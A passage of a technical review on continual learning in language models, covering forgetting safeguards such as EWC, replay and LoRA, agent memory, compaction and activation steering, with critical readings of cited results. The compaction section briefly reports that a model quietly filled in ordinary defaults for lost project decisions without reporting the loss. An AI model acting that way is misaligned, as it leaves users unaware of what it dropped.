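where $F_i$ is the Fisher information for weight $i$, estimated on old data. The penalty is the curvature formula $\frac{1}{2}d^\top Hd$ with $H$ reduced to its diagonal, so it ignores interactions between weights.

In the earlier two-weight example, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and the true curvatures in place of $F_i$, training ends at about (0.01, 0.98), close to the least damaging solution. With $\lambda = 1$, it ends at (0.005, 0.498), only halfway to solving the new task. The penalty can therefore steer training toward a less damaging solution, but too strong a penalty keeps the model from fully learning the new task.

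Learning without Forgetting, a method that Li and Hoiem developed for image classifiers, penalises changes to the model's outputs instead of its weights. For a language model, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\ \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

A KL penalty on the new task's inputs discourages the model from diverging from the old model, which acts as the teacher, so the method needs no old data. *RL's Razor* found that this same divergence predicted forgetting. However, the penalty discourages changes on the inputs where the model is supposed to change. With replay, the penalty applies to old text, so it conflicts less with the new task.

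*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on eight tasks in turn, with 50 examples of each. The table shows how much accuracy on a task changed from just after the model learned it to the end of training. The replay runs stored 100 examples of each earlier task.

| Safeguard | Change on earlier tasks (points) |
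|---|---|
| None | −7.6 |
| EWC | −6.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | −2.9 |
| Replay, 10% of training | −2.5 |
| Replay, 50% of training | −0.6 |

EWC's small advantage over no safeguard is well within the variation between runs. Accuracy on a task just after training was 66–67% with Learning without Forgetting, with replay, and with no safeguard, so neither method made the model learn less. All these figures measure forgetting of recently trained tasks, not of the model's original abilities.

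### Whether the choice of teacher matters

A model that learns many tasks in turn leaves a series of snapshots, any of which could serve as the teacher. In July 2026, Meng and colleagues published an audit of how much the choice matters. They trained a model on 15 tasks in turn with different teachers:

| Teacher | Final average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4 |
| The original model | 65.9 |
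| The latest snapshot | 70.3 |
| A random snapshot for each batch | 71.5 |
| The snapshot with the lowest loss on each batch | 71.5 |
| The snapshot from the most similar task | 72.4 |

A random teacher did as well as the one that best predicted the answers, and its score differed from the highest by no more than the variation between runs. Meng and colleagues conclude that the teacher mainly stops the model from drifting, and that its knowledge of particular tasks adds little. When they tested this by distilling only the difference between the teacher and the original model, accuracy fell to 51.6%, worse than with no teacher.

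"Random" here means a random earlier snapshot of the same model, and the audit doesn't show that an unrelated or untrained model would work. The original model gave only about half of the benefit, so it probably mattered that the snapshots had learned some of the tasks. Choosing carefully among snapshots was not worth the effort, and storing only the latest one gave most of the improvement. Someone who fine-tunes a model once can use the original, which has the abilities they want to protect.

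A shorter experiment with three tasks suggests that replay can make the teacher unnecessary for the tasks it covers. Accuracy on the replayed task did not fall even without a teacher.

### LoRA

LoRA limits what training can change. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the narrow matrices, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. With a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, instead of 16.8 million. People mostly use LoRA to save memory, but it may also reduce forgetting.

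The best-known early evidence comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code. Full fine-tuning raised the model's score on programming problems to 26.3%, and LoRA with a rank of 256 raised it to 22.4%. On three older multiple-choice tests, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%.

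LoRA gave little protection during training on mathematical web pages. LoRA and full fine-tuning both ended at about 61% on tests of old abilities, but full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on school mathematics, compared with 20.3% for LoRA. When the training data were questions and answers, high-rank LoRA learned about as much as full fine-tuning. It forgot less for the same gain on code, but full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematics. Lowering the rank generally reduced both learning and forgetting.

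Later results also disagree about whether LoRA forgets less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but that it could forget more at high learning rates. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-weight model on mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage, since Biderman and colleagues found it very sensitive to the learning rate.

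LoRA may also forget less because it learns less, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) trained BERT, an older model that classifies text, on four tasks in turn. Forgetting of the first three tasks averaged 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still had higher average accuracy at the end, at 64.5% compared with 59.5%.

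These figures are enough to work out how well each model had learned the tasks in the first place. The last task had no time to fade, so average accuracy just after training on each task is the final average plus three-quarters of the forgetting:

| Method | Just after each task (%) | At the end (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.4 | 64.5 | 19.9 |
| Full fine-tuning with EWC | 78.6 | 67.0 | 15.5 |
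| LoRA | 60.0 | 59.5 | 0.6 |

Each task has only two possible labels, so guessing would score 50%. LoRA forgot almost nothing because it had learned little. EWC reduced forgetting only slightly but ended with the highest accuracy, although Pandey ran it with different random seeds. LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same learning rate here too, so a higher rate might have let LoRA learn more.

When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, LoRA's forgetting averaged only 5.6 points, but its accuracy on one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, fell by about 36 points.

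Pandey also tried freezing parts of BERT without LoRA. Forgetting was 13.2 points with 93% of the weights frozen, 5.2 with 95.1% frozen and 3.1 when only the final classifier could change. LoRA's protection in this study therefore seems to come from training few weights rather than from the low-rank form of its update.

### Choosing which weights can change

If LoRA protects a model only by limiting how much it can learn, it might be better to restrict the changes that most damage old abilities. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* with LaLoRA, which applies an EWC-style penalty to the LoRA weights. Estimating the curvature for the penalty takes little compute because there are so few of these weights, and one batch from each of three older datasets was enough.

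They trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics and compared LaLoRA with ordinary LoRA and with a penalty that treats all LoRA weights equally. For each penalty, they chose a strong setting to preserve old abilities and a weaker one to favour learning:

| Method | Older tests (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, strong | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, weaker | 63.5 | 25.3 |
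| Equal penalty, strong | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Equal penalty, weaker | 63.3 | 24.8 |

The strong version of LaLoRA kept accuracy on old tasks four points higher than LoRA did, and its mathematics score was 0.8 points lower, a difference within the noise. An equally weighted penalty that gave similar protection lowered the mathematics score by 6.4 points. At weaker settings, the two penalties performed about the same, so the curvature estimate seems useful mainly for strong protection.

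The researchers estimated curvature on the same three datasets they used to test forgetting, so LaLoRA may protect other abilities less well than the ones tested. But estimating it on only the pronoun-resolution dataset or only the science-question dataset also reduced forgetting on the other two.

Source-shielded updates (SSU) freeze the most important weights. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) used SSU to train English-language OLMo 2 models in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. The training data in these languages was only ordinary text, with no examples of instructions and answers.

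Before training, the researchers run 500 samples of old instruction data through the model. They score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it receives, $s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2$. Each column of a weight matrix contains all the weights applied to one input feature. The researchers add up the scores in each column, freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals, and train the rest normally. The table shows results for the 7-billion-weight model, averaged over the five languages. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training.

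| Training | Instructions in English (%) | Mathematics in English (%) | Translation into new language (score) | Knowledge in new language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 79.6 | 20.1 | 30.4 |
| All weights | 45.6 | 60.8 | 30.7 | 32.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 66.9 | 72.1 | 19.9 | 29.9 |
| Random columns frozen | 60.8 | 68.3 | 30.2 | 32.4 |
| SSU | 66.9 | 75.2 | 31.0 | 33.3 |

SSU learned at least as much as full fine-tuning and preserved far more of the model's English abilities. On English-only tests, scores fell by an average of 3.4% of their original values with SSU and 20.3% with full fine-tuning. In the 13-billion-weight model, the falls were 2.8% and 22.3%. AdaLoRA also preserved English well, but on these two measures the model learned nothing in the new languages.

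One form of forgetting was answering English questions in a mixture of languages. The SSU models did this in 1.0% of their answers, compared with 6.4% for models trained with whole matrices frozen at random. This language mixing resembles the format failures in earlier experiments.

In the Igbo experiment, freezing important columns kept the instruction-following score at 67.0%, while freezing important weights individually let it fall to 45.7%. Freezing more columns protected English better, but the model learned less Igbo. The researchers recommend freezing at least 60% if the old abilities matter most and less than 40% if the new language does. They did not tune the learning rate for each method or compare SSU with replay, so a simpler safeguard might have achieved some of the same benefit.

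### Combining safeguards and replacing old data

Some of these methods combine two safeguards. LaLoRA adds EWC's penalty to LoRA, while replay with a KL loss applies the penalty from Learning without Forgetting to old text. Meng and colleagues' method replays examples from the most similar earlier tasks and uses snapshots as teachers. In their eight-task experiment, final accuracy was 68.4% with this method, 65.6% with ordinary replay and 58.4% with no safeguard. The results for ordinary replay varied by about three points between runs, so the method's benefit over ordinary replay is uncertain. Freezing columns should also work with replay, but Yamaguchi and colleagues leave that combination for future work.

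The safeguards differ in what someone has to keep or obtain from before fine-tuning:

| Safeguard | Old data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | Enough varied text to avoid repetition | None |
| Self-generated replay | None | The old model, to write the text |
| EWC | A sample to estimate importance | A copy of the old weights |
| Learning without Forgetting | None | The old model, as teacher |
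| LoRA | None | None |
| LaLoRA | A few batches | The starting LoRA weights |
| Source-shielded updates | 128 to 500 samples | None |

When the original training data are unavailable, substitute data are often good enough. OLMo 3's training text protected a Llama model as long as the loss was KL, and Yamaguchi and colleagues got nearly the same results with Alpaca's public instructions as with OLMo 2's own. The substitute should still exercise the abilities the user needs. A model that has to keep following instructions probably needs replay data that includes conversations as well as web pages.

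## Transferring knowledge through the prompt or an external memory

A frozen model can learn from text in its prompt without forgetting anything, but the text must teach the skill, fit in the prompt and not interfere with other tasks.

### Examples, documents and lessons

The simplest method is to put a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. When there is too much text to fit in the prompt, a program searches the text for the most relevant passages and adds only those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

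Models can be very good at looking up facts in a prompt. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 invented drug measurements. The largest set nearly filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. The model answered at least 97% of questions correctly in every run. With 8,000 measurements, the prompt was too long and the request failed.

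Skills are harder to pass on this way. Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, on mathematics problems with pictures. It scored 62.7% alone, 63.1% with solved examples in its prompt and 63.9% with retrieved ones. It scored 70.2% with written lessons, which are general advice such as a reminder to check that a geometric solution keeps the points in the required order.

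### Lessons from repeated attempts

Training-Free GRPO produces such lessons by imitating GRPO, the RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. One model does all the work:

1. The model attempts each question several times with the current library of lessons in its prompt. The library starts empty.
2. A program scores each attempt against the correct answer.
3. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, the model summarises them and explains the difference. It skips questions where all attempts scored the same, for which GRPO's advantages would be zero.
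4. The model turns each explanation into a short lesson.
5. After a batch of questions, the model uses the new lessons to add, edit or delete items in the library.

The main experiment in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights. The model practised on 100 mathematics problems, with five attempts at each, in three rounds. The table shows its accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, before and after it received the lessons. The last three rows show variants of the method with the code tool.

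| Setting | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 68.6 → 72.6 | 52.9 → 54.0 |
| With a tool for running code | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |
| Lessons written without practice | 80.0 → 79.8 | 67.9 → 67.3 |
| One attempt per question | 80.0 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 69.3 |
| No correct answers supplied | 80.0 → 80.7 | 67.9 → 68.9 |

The model wrote useful lessons only when it could compare its own attempts at a problem, and it did better when it was given the correct answers. These differences are small, however. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the largest gain is fewer than two problems. Running every problem 32 times reduces the noise in the model's answers but doesn't make up for the small number of problems. Gains elsewhere make chance a less likely explanation. Accuracy on a web-search test rose from 63.2% to 67.8%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and 5.9 points on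 the two AIME tests.

Learning the mathematics lessons cost about $18, while the researchers estimate that training ReTool, a 32-billion-weight model, with RL cost about $10,000. But the frozen model costs more to use, at about $0.02 per problem compared with $0.005 for ReTool on fully used hardware. At those prices, ReTool would recoup its higher training cost after roughly 670,000 problems. The $0.02 covers 60,000 input tokens per problem, many of them the agent's own earlier work, so it is unclear how much the lessons add.

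### Lessons from a stronger teacher

In TED, the teacher writes the lessons. Both models shorten their reasoning to a list of steps, and the teacher then compares the lists. The teacher's solution serves as a guide only if its answer is correct. In the experiments, the teacher was Kimi-K2.5 and the student had five attempts at each question.

The library holds at most 15 lessons or 4,000 tokens. When it exceeds either limit, the teacher merges, rewrites or deletes lessons, keeping those the student reports using most often. Without this step, accuracy on the picture problems fell to 59.4%, below the 62.7% the student scored with no lessons, so too many lessons can reduce accuracy. Choosing lessons at random gave 63.2%.

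Yuan and colleagues also trained the student's weights by distillation on the same numbers of questions:

| Training questions | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED (%) | 70.2 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Distillation into the weights (%) | 62.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

With 100 questions, TED cost $12.60 and distillation cost $288. But distillation taught the student almost nothing from so few questions, so the comparison doesn't show what a useful training run would cost. By 500 questions, distillation was slightly ahead of TED. Its lead with the most data is uncertain, because the paper also reports 72.9% for distillation on all 3,940 questions, which is lower than the result it reports for 3,000.

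Part of TED's benefit does not depend on the teacher knowing more than the student, since the student still reached 65.6% when it acted as its own teacher. Larger students gained less, and the 235-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL rose only from 74.6% to 76.2%. All the tests covered mathematics or visual puzzles, so they don't show how much distillation made the student forget, or whether TED's lessons had side effects on other kinds of work.

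### The mathematics agent that scored 18.3% on web search

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* presents one table as evidence that lessons avoid the narrowing caused by training. The version below names each system's base model and adds DeepSeek's scores without lessons, which come from the paper's other experiments.

| System | Base model | Learned | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Web search (%) |
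|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | Qwen2.5-32B | – | 29.6 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| ReTool | Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics, in the weights | 67.0 | 49.3 | 18.3 |
| MiroThinker | Qwen3-32B | Web search, in the weights | 43.5 | 36.8 | 53.6 |
| Untrained agent | DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 80.0 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| Training-Free GRPO | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Separate lessons for each | 82.7 | 73.3 | 67.8 |

ReTool and the first untrained agent share a base model, so their scores are comparable. Training on mathematics more than doubled the AIME scores and lowered the web-search score by 13.6 points. This is good evidence of forgetting in one model, although the score alone doesn't show whether the model lost the ability to search or changed how it uses tools.

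The paper also cites MiroThinker as a case of narrowing because it did worse than ReTool at mathematics. But MiroThinker started from a different model, Qwen3-32B, which scored 29.1% and 19.5% on the two AIME tests with extended reasoning switched off. MiroThinker scored higher, possibly because it became better at mathematics while learning to search the web, or because it used extended reasoning.

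DeepSeek is about 20 times the size of the other models, and it scored 63.2% on web search before it had any lessons. It then used mathematics lessons for mathematics and web lessons for web search, so its results don't show that lessons have no side effects. Testing for side effects would require running DeepSeek on web search with the mathematics lessons in its prompt, which hasn't been done.

An operator can still load only the library that suits a request, but this advantage is not unique to text, because an operator could also switch between LoRA adapters to suit each request.

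TED comes closer to the missing experiment. Lessons learned from text problems raised the score on picture problems from 62.7% to 69.2%, and lessons from picture problems raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 67.3% to 68.6%. However, both sets of lessons were about mathematics.

### Learning during deployment

An agent that serves customers could write lessons from its daily work. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with simulated bank customers. The agent could search about 700 policy documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, in a new conversation each time, and an attempt succeeded if it left the bank's database in the correct state.

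After every conversation, the agent recorded a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one version it learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct actions after each failure. The researchers then let each model read the memory the other had built from corrections. The table shows average success over the four attempts:

| Model | No memory (%) | Success or failure only (%) | Corrections (%) | Other model's memory (%) |
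|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | Not tested | 39.7 | 31.4 |

Both models improved with memory, and each benefited from the other's memory. But the tasks repeated and the corrections contained the solutions, so the results mainly show that an agent can reuse a solution when the same request is reworded.

The first attempts are more informative about side effects because the agent tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so for most of that round its memory held lessons from other tasks. Mistral Large solved six tasks without memory, five when it learned from success or failure, and nine with corrections. Lessons from one task therefore neither helped nor harmed performance on others by much.

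Tablan and colleagues also looked at the 13 tasks that Mistral Large had solved at least once without memory. With memory, it solved 11 of them when learning from success or failure and 10 with corrections, a decline they consider within chance. With so few tasks, a moderate side effect would be hard to detect. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which developed the memory system they tested.

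### Outdated and conflicting memories

If a traveller used to prefer window seats but now wants an aisle seat, a search of an agent's memory for seating preferences could return both the old and new notes, or only the old one. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 50 travel-planning cases. A search program gave the agent three notes from its memory, and the researchers measured how often the agent acted on a valid update.

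It did so in 84% of cases at first. They then added eight notes of different kinds and tried two search methods. One matched words, and the other compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

| Notes added | Word matching (%) | Comparing meanings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84 | 80 |
| Unrelated | 82 | 66 |
| Repeated history | 50 | 38 |
| Conflicting values for the same detail | 34 | 40 |

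Adding conflicting notes did far more damage than unrelated ones. In a separate test, increasing the memory from about 3 notes to 135 lowered the use of valid updates only from 51.0% to 45.5%.

With word matching, conflicting notes pushed the correct one out of the top three in 66% of cases, but the agent was always right when it received the correct note. When the search compared meanings, it found the correct note in 54% of cases, and the agent still got about a quarter of those wrong. Better search would be enough to fix the failures with word matching, but when the search compares meanings, the model also has to identify which note is current.

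The wording of false notes also affected how often the agent accepted them. It accepted at most 2% of those that mentioned a recent change in passing. It accepted more of those worded as authoritative corrections: 26% when it searched by matching words and 14% when it searched by meaning.

Ding and colleagues reduced the problem without changing the language model. They trained a small program to set the weight given to each kind of search, and included conflicting notes in its training data. Accuracy on new travel cases with conflicting notes was 68.6%, compared with 38.6% when the program was trained on cases without them.

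### What compaction removes

When a long conversation fills the context window, many agents use compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary. Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. The model then answered 40% of questions correctly and replied that it did not have the information for the other 60%.

That result comes from a single run with 20 questions, so its standard error is about 11 percentage points. In another experiment from the same paper, the same model answered only 25% correctly when the text was cut to half its length, and none when it was cut to a fifth. The loss therefore depends on more than the length of the summary.

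They also placed 20 unusual project decisions in a long conversation, such as allowing seven retries instead of the usual three. After one, two and three rounds of compaction, 91%, 62% and 46% of the decisions survived, averaged over five runs. The model used ordinary defaults in place of the missing decisions without reporting the loss, which a user could easily overlook.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar weakness in real coding sessions. Of the 269 instructions users gave in 44 sessions, 81% survived the next compaction. Agents lost instructions on how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In a separate test with three kinds of rule, agents lost an average of 0.92 of them at the first compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

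A safer method is to store each fact separately. Zahn and Chana stored each fact under a key made from its subject and property, such as a drug and its strength against a particular protein. Compaction does not change this store, and the agent answered every question in the compaction tests correctly. But when users phrased questions unusually, the program sometimes looked up the wrong key, and accuracy fell to 80%.

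The store is also much cheaper, at about $0.002 per question compared with $0.57 when all 7,000 facts are in the prompt. Ordinary search also avoids the long prompt, but it can fail on near-duplicates. Among documents that differed in little more than a number, search by meaning ranked the right one first only 20% of the time.

### Whether lost text can come back

The review *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that external storage "changes rather than resolves" the stability–plasticity dilemma. New notes leave old ones intact but compete with them in searches. An old note that the search no longer finds is as useless to the agent as a deleted one, and the review calls this functional forgetting.

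The travel experiment supports the argument, since the correct notes were always in the memory. This kind of loss is also easier to repair, because removing the eight added notes would return the agent to its starting accuracy of 84%. By contrast, brief retraining restored almost none of what Yi-6B had lost when trained at a high learning rate.

The owner of a damaged model can restore an old checkpoint, but this discards everything the model has learned since. With an external memory, an operator can correct one note and keep the rest. The correction may be incomplete because, according to the review, summaries and lessons based on the old note can remain.

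Text that drops out of the prompt can be recovered only if someone keeps the original. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent read ten facts from a file, which the researchers then deleted. Without an external memory, 106 of the agent's later summaries contained none of the facts. The agent once recovered the facts by accident through its own search, and its next two summaries included all ten, but they were gone again one compaction later.

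When an external memory put the facts back into the prompt after every compaction, 53 summaries contained all ten facts, but 85 still contained none. The facts remained available because the memory restored them each time. An agent therefore needs a complete record outside its context window and a way to return the relevant parts to the prompt.

### What context and weights can each hold

Some material will not fit into a prompt, and some is so widely useful that searching for it every time is wasteful. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derive a law for comparing the two places where a model can keep new data. They measure the benefit in bits. If a model gives the correct answer probability $p$, its cost is $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the gain $\Gamma$ is the reduction in that cost after the model receives the data. On average,

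$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q;Z) + \text{KL}(P_Q\,\|\,p_0) - \text{decoding loss}.$$

$Z$ is what the model keeps of the data, either in its processed context or in its new weights, and $I(Q;Z)$ is the information $Z$ contains about the answer $Q$. The KL term is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations from its original probabilities $p_0$ to the true answer frequencies $P_Q$. The decoding loss is the benefit the model misses by using $Z$ poorly.

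Suppose a company's records list which of four equally busy depots serves each customer. Without the records, a model gives each depot a probability of 25%, so its loss on the correct answer is 2 bits. The records contain those 2 bits, and the model's general expectations need no correction. If the model gives the correct depot a probability of 50% after receiving the records, its loss falls to 1 bit, which means it has used only half of the information available. The calculation is the same whether the records are in the prompt or the weights.

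The two places have different limits. A prompt can supply only information that fits in the context window. A model with $P$ weights stored at $b$ bits each can hold at most $bP$ bits, and after full fine-tuning the new and old data share that space:

$$I(\theta; D_{\text{new}}) + I(\theta; D_{\text{old}}) \le bP$$

The inequality assumes that the two sets of data are independent. Because a model may have spare capacity, the inequality doesn't imply that fine-tuning always causes forgetting. It is consistent with the finding by Marek and colleagues that small, heavily trained models lost English as they learned Spanish. Text in a prompt takes up none of the model's capacity for storing data.

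Chlon and Huang tested the law on a small transformer that had to infer a hidden numerical rule from examples. When all the examples fitted in the context window, reading them beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. When the window held only 16 examples, fine-tuning did better once there were at least 256 examples in total. At 1,024 examples, fine-tuning gained 10.7 bits out of a possible 11.5, while the context still held only the last 16 examples.

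Fine-tuning can work better than a prompt even when the material fits in the prompt. The 2019 language model GPT-2 predicted new Shakespeare passages better after fine-tuning than with the same training passages in its prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The prompt contained everything the model needed, so GPT-2 must have used it poorly. The law measures only the benefit for the new material, so a full decision would have to subtract any forgetting or side effects.

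A more practical comparison comes from Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,146 questions about ten simulated software projects:

| Where the model kept the information | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11.8 |
| A summary after three compactions, plus later work | 36.8 |
| LoRA weights | 80.4 |
| The full original conversation, in the prompt | 90.1 |

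The model did best with the full text, but LoRA preserved much more than repeated summaries did. LoRA had an advantage in this comparison because another model had first extracted about 920 facts per project from the complete conversations and turned them into roughly 18,000 practice exchanges. A searchable store could have held the same facts without training, but Dennis and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test the model's general abilities, so it is unknown how much forgetting the training caused.

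## Transferring a skill by changing activations or output probabilities

A prompt can pass on a skill only if someone can put the skill into words. Researchers can also transfer a skill without describing it. They compare a model that has the skill with one that lacks it, then use the difference to change another model's activations or logits.

### How to make a steering vector

A steering vector is usually the average activation at one layer on texts with a behaviour, minus the average on texts without it. For example, if activations had only two numbers instead of a thousand or more, and averaged (3, 1) on polite texts and (1, 1) on rude ones, the steering vector for politeness would be (2, 0). Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations at the same layer while the model writes should make its answers more polite.

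Activation steering works only if models represent concepts as directions in their activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues argue that the hypothesis needs to hold only approximately. They trace steering back to image generators, in which moving along one direction could change a person's facial expression. Some early steering vectors for language models came from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) note that averaging over many pairs gives a more stable direction. They also warn that the best layer to steer depends on the model, and that changing activations can make a model less fluent or worse at reasoning.

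Most steering vectors change style or safety behaviour in the model they came from. In April 2026 Balasubramanian and colleagues described UNLOCK, a method for moving reasoning skills between models of different sizes.

### How UNLOCK works

UNLOCK needs a source model without the skill, a version of the same model with the skill, and a target model to receive it. In one experiment these were Qwen3-4B before post-training, Qwen3-4B after post-training, and Qwen3-14B before post-training.

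1. **Extract the direction.** Both source models read the same $n$ prompts. At every layer, UNLOCK takes the activations for the last token of each prompt and subtracts those of the model without the skill from those of the model with it. It then reduces the $n$ differences to one vector $v_S$ per layer. This is either their average or their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most around the average.
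2. **Align the two models.** The source's vector doesn't fit the target, because the two models' activations can differ in length and meaning. UNLOCK therefore runs the source without the skill and the target on the same prompts, pairing layers at the same relative depth. In each model it finds the $k$ directions that account for most of the activations, and describes each activation by $k$ numbers. It then finds the $k \times k$ matrix $W$ that best predicts the target's numbers from the source's.
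3. **Add and rescale.** While the target writes, UNLOCK adds the translated vector at every layer, then restores the activation's original length.

The second step is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert \hat X_S W - \hat X_T \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad v_T = V_T\,(W^*)^\top V_S^\top\, v_S$$

Each row of $\hat X_S$ and $\hat X_T$ holds the $k$ numbers for one prompt. The columns of $V_S$ and $V_T$ are the $k$ directions in each model. Read from right to left, the second formula reduces the source vector to $k$ numbers, translates them, and expands the result to the length of the target's activations.

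For the third step, let $\hat h$ and $\hat v$ be the activation and the translated vector, each divided by its own length. The new activation is

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\hat h + \alpha \hat v}{\lVert \hat h + \alpha \hat v\rVert}.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and the steering strength $\alpha$ is 0.5, the activation $h$ has length 5, so $\hat h$ is (0.6, 0.8). Adding half of $v$ gives (1.1, 0.8), which has length of about 1.36. Rescaling this to length 5 gives about (4.04, 2.94).

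The second number fell from 4 to 2.94, although $v$ is zero there. Because the length stays fixed, strengthening one direction usually weakens the others, including any that other abilities use. At a strength of 0.1, the change would be much smaller, giving about (3.29, 3.76). That strength worked best in half of the 24 step-by-step reasoning experiments for which the researchers list their settings, and the best strengths in the other half ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. However, UNLOCK makes the change at every layer, so small changes can add up.

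Balasubramanian and colleagues call the method "label-free" because the first two steps need no correct answers, but their search for the best settings, including $n$, $k$ and $\alpha$, does need correct answers. The best settings differed between models and tests, and transfer often worked only within a small range of settings.

A large $k$ caused Qwen1.5-14B to work out an English word problem in Chinese, though its answer was numerically right. This happened with 512 prompts ($n$) and 512 directions ($k$), the values that worked best for this model on another mathematics test.

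### Reasoning step by step

In the first experiments, the two source versions were the same model with different prompts, one to give only the answer and the other to think step by step. With UNLOCK, the target always received the answer-only prompt, so any step-by-step reasoning had to come from the vector. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests, in per cent. The last column shows the target's accuracy without UNLOCK but with a step-by-step prompt.

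| Target | Source | Answer-only prompt | The same prompt with UNLOCK | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 20.4 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 30.1 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-1B | 21.1 | 46.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 9.2 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 16.2 | 17.9 | 18.0 |

UNLOCK produced large gains in four of the five models, but a short step-by-step prompt would have produced nearly all of them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, UNLOCK raised Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy from 8.0% to 20.1%, and the prompt alone raised it to 17.9%. Gemma-2-2B gained only 1.6 points on average from UNLOCK, and the prompt hardly helped it either.

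The vector can also transfer between model families. A vector from Qwen1.5-14B raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics from 3.0% to 60.5%, about as much as the vector from Gemma's own smaller model did. Accuracy changed little in models that already reasoned step by step. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, fell from 90.3% to 89.3% on simple word problems.

### Skills from post-training

The second set of experiments is a harder test because every model received the step-by-step prompt. The vector, which came from the difference between a base model and its post-trained version, therefore had to add something the prompt did not.

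Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the vector and the alignment in two ways. The "same-test" version used 32 questions set aside from the test in question. The "general" version used a large number of problems from MATH and applied the result to every test. These are the accuracies for Qwen3, in per cent:

| Model | AGIEval Math | DeepMind Math | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
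| 4B base | 52.3 | 71.3 | 27.5 | 19.7 |
| 4B base, same-test vector from 14B | 58.9 | 75.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 |
| 4B base, general vector from 14B | 49.5 | 72.9 | 25.7 | 20.8 |
| 4B post-trained | 75.6 | 88.4 | 31.5 | 39.8 |
| 14B base | 61.1 | 78.8 | 34.7 | 29.0 |
| 14B base, same-test vector from 4B | 64.1 | 79.9 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
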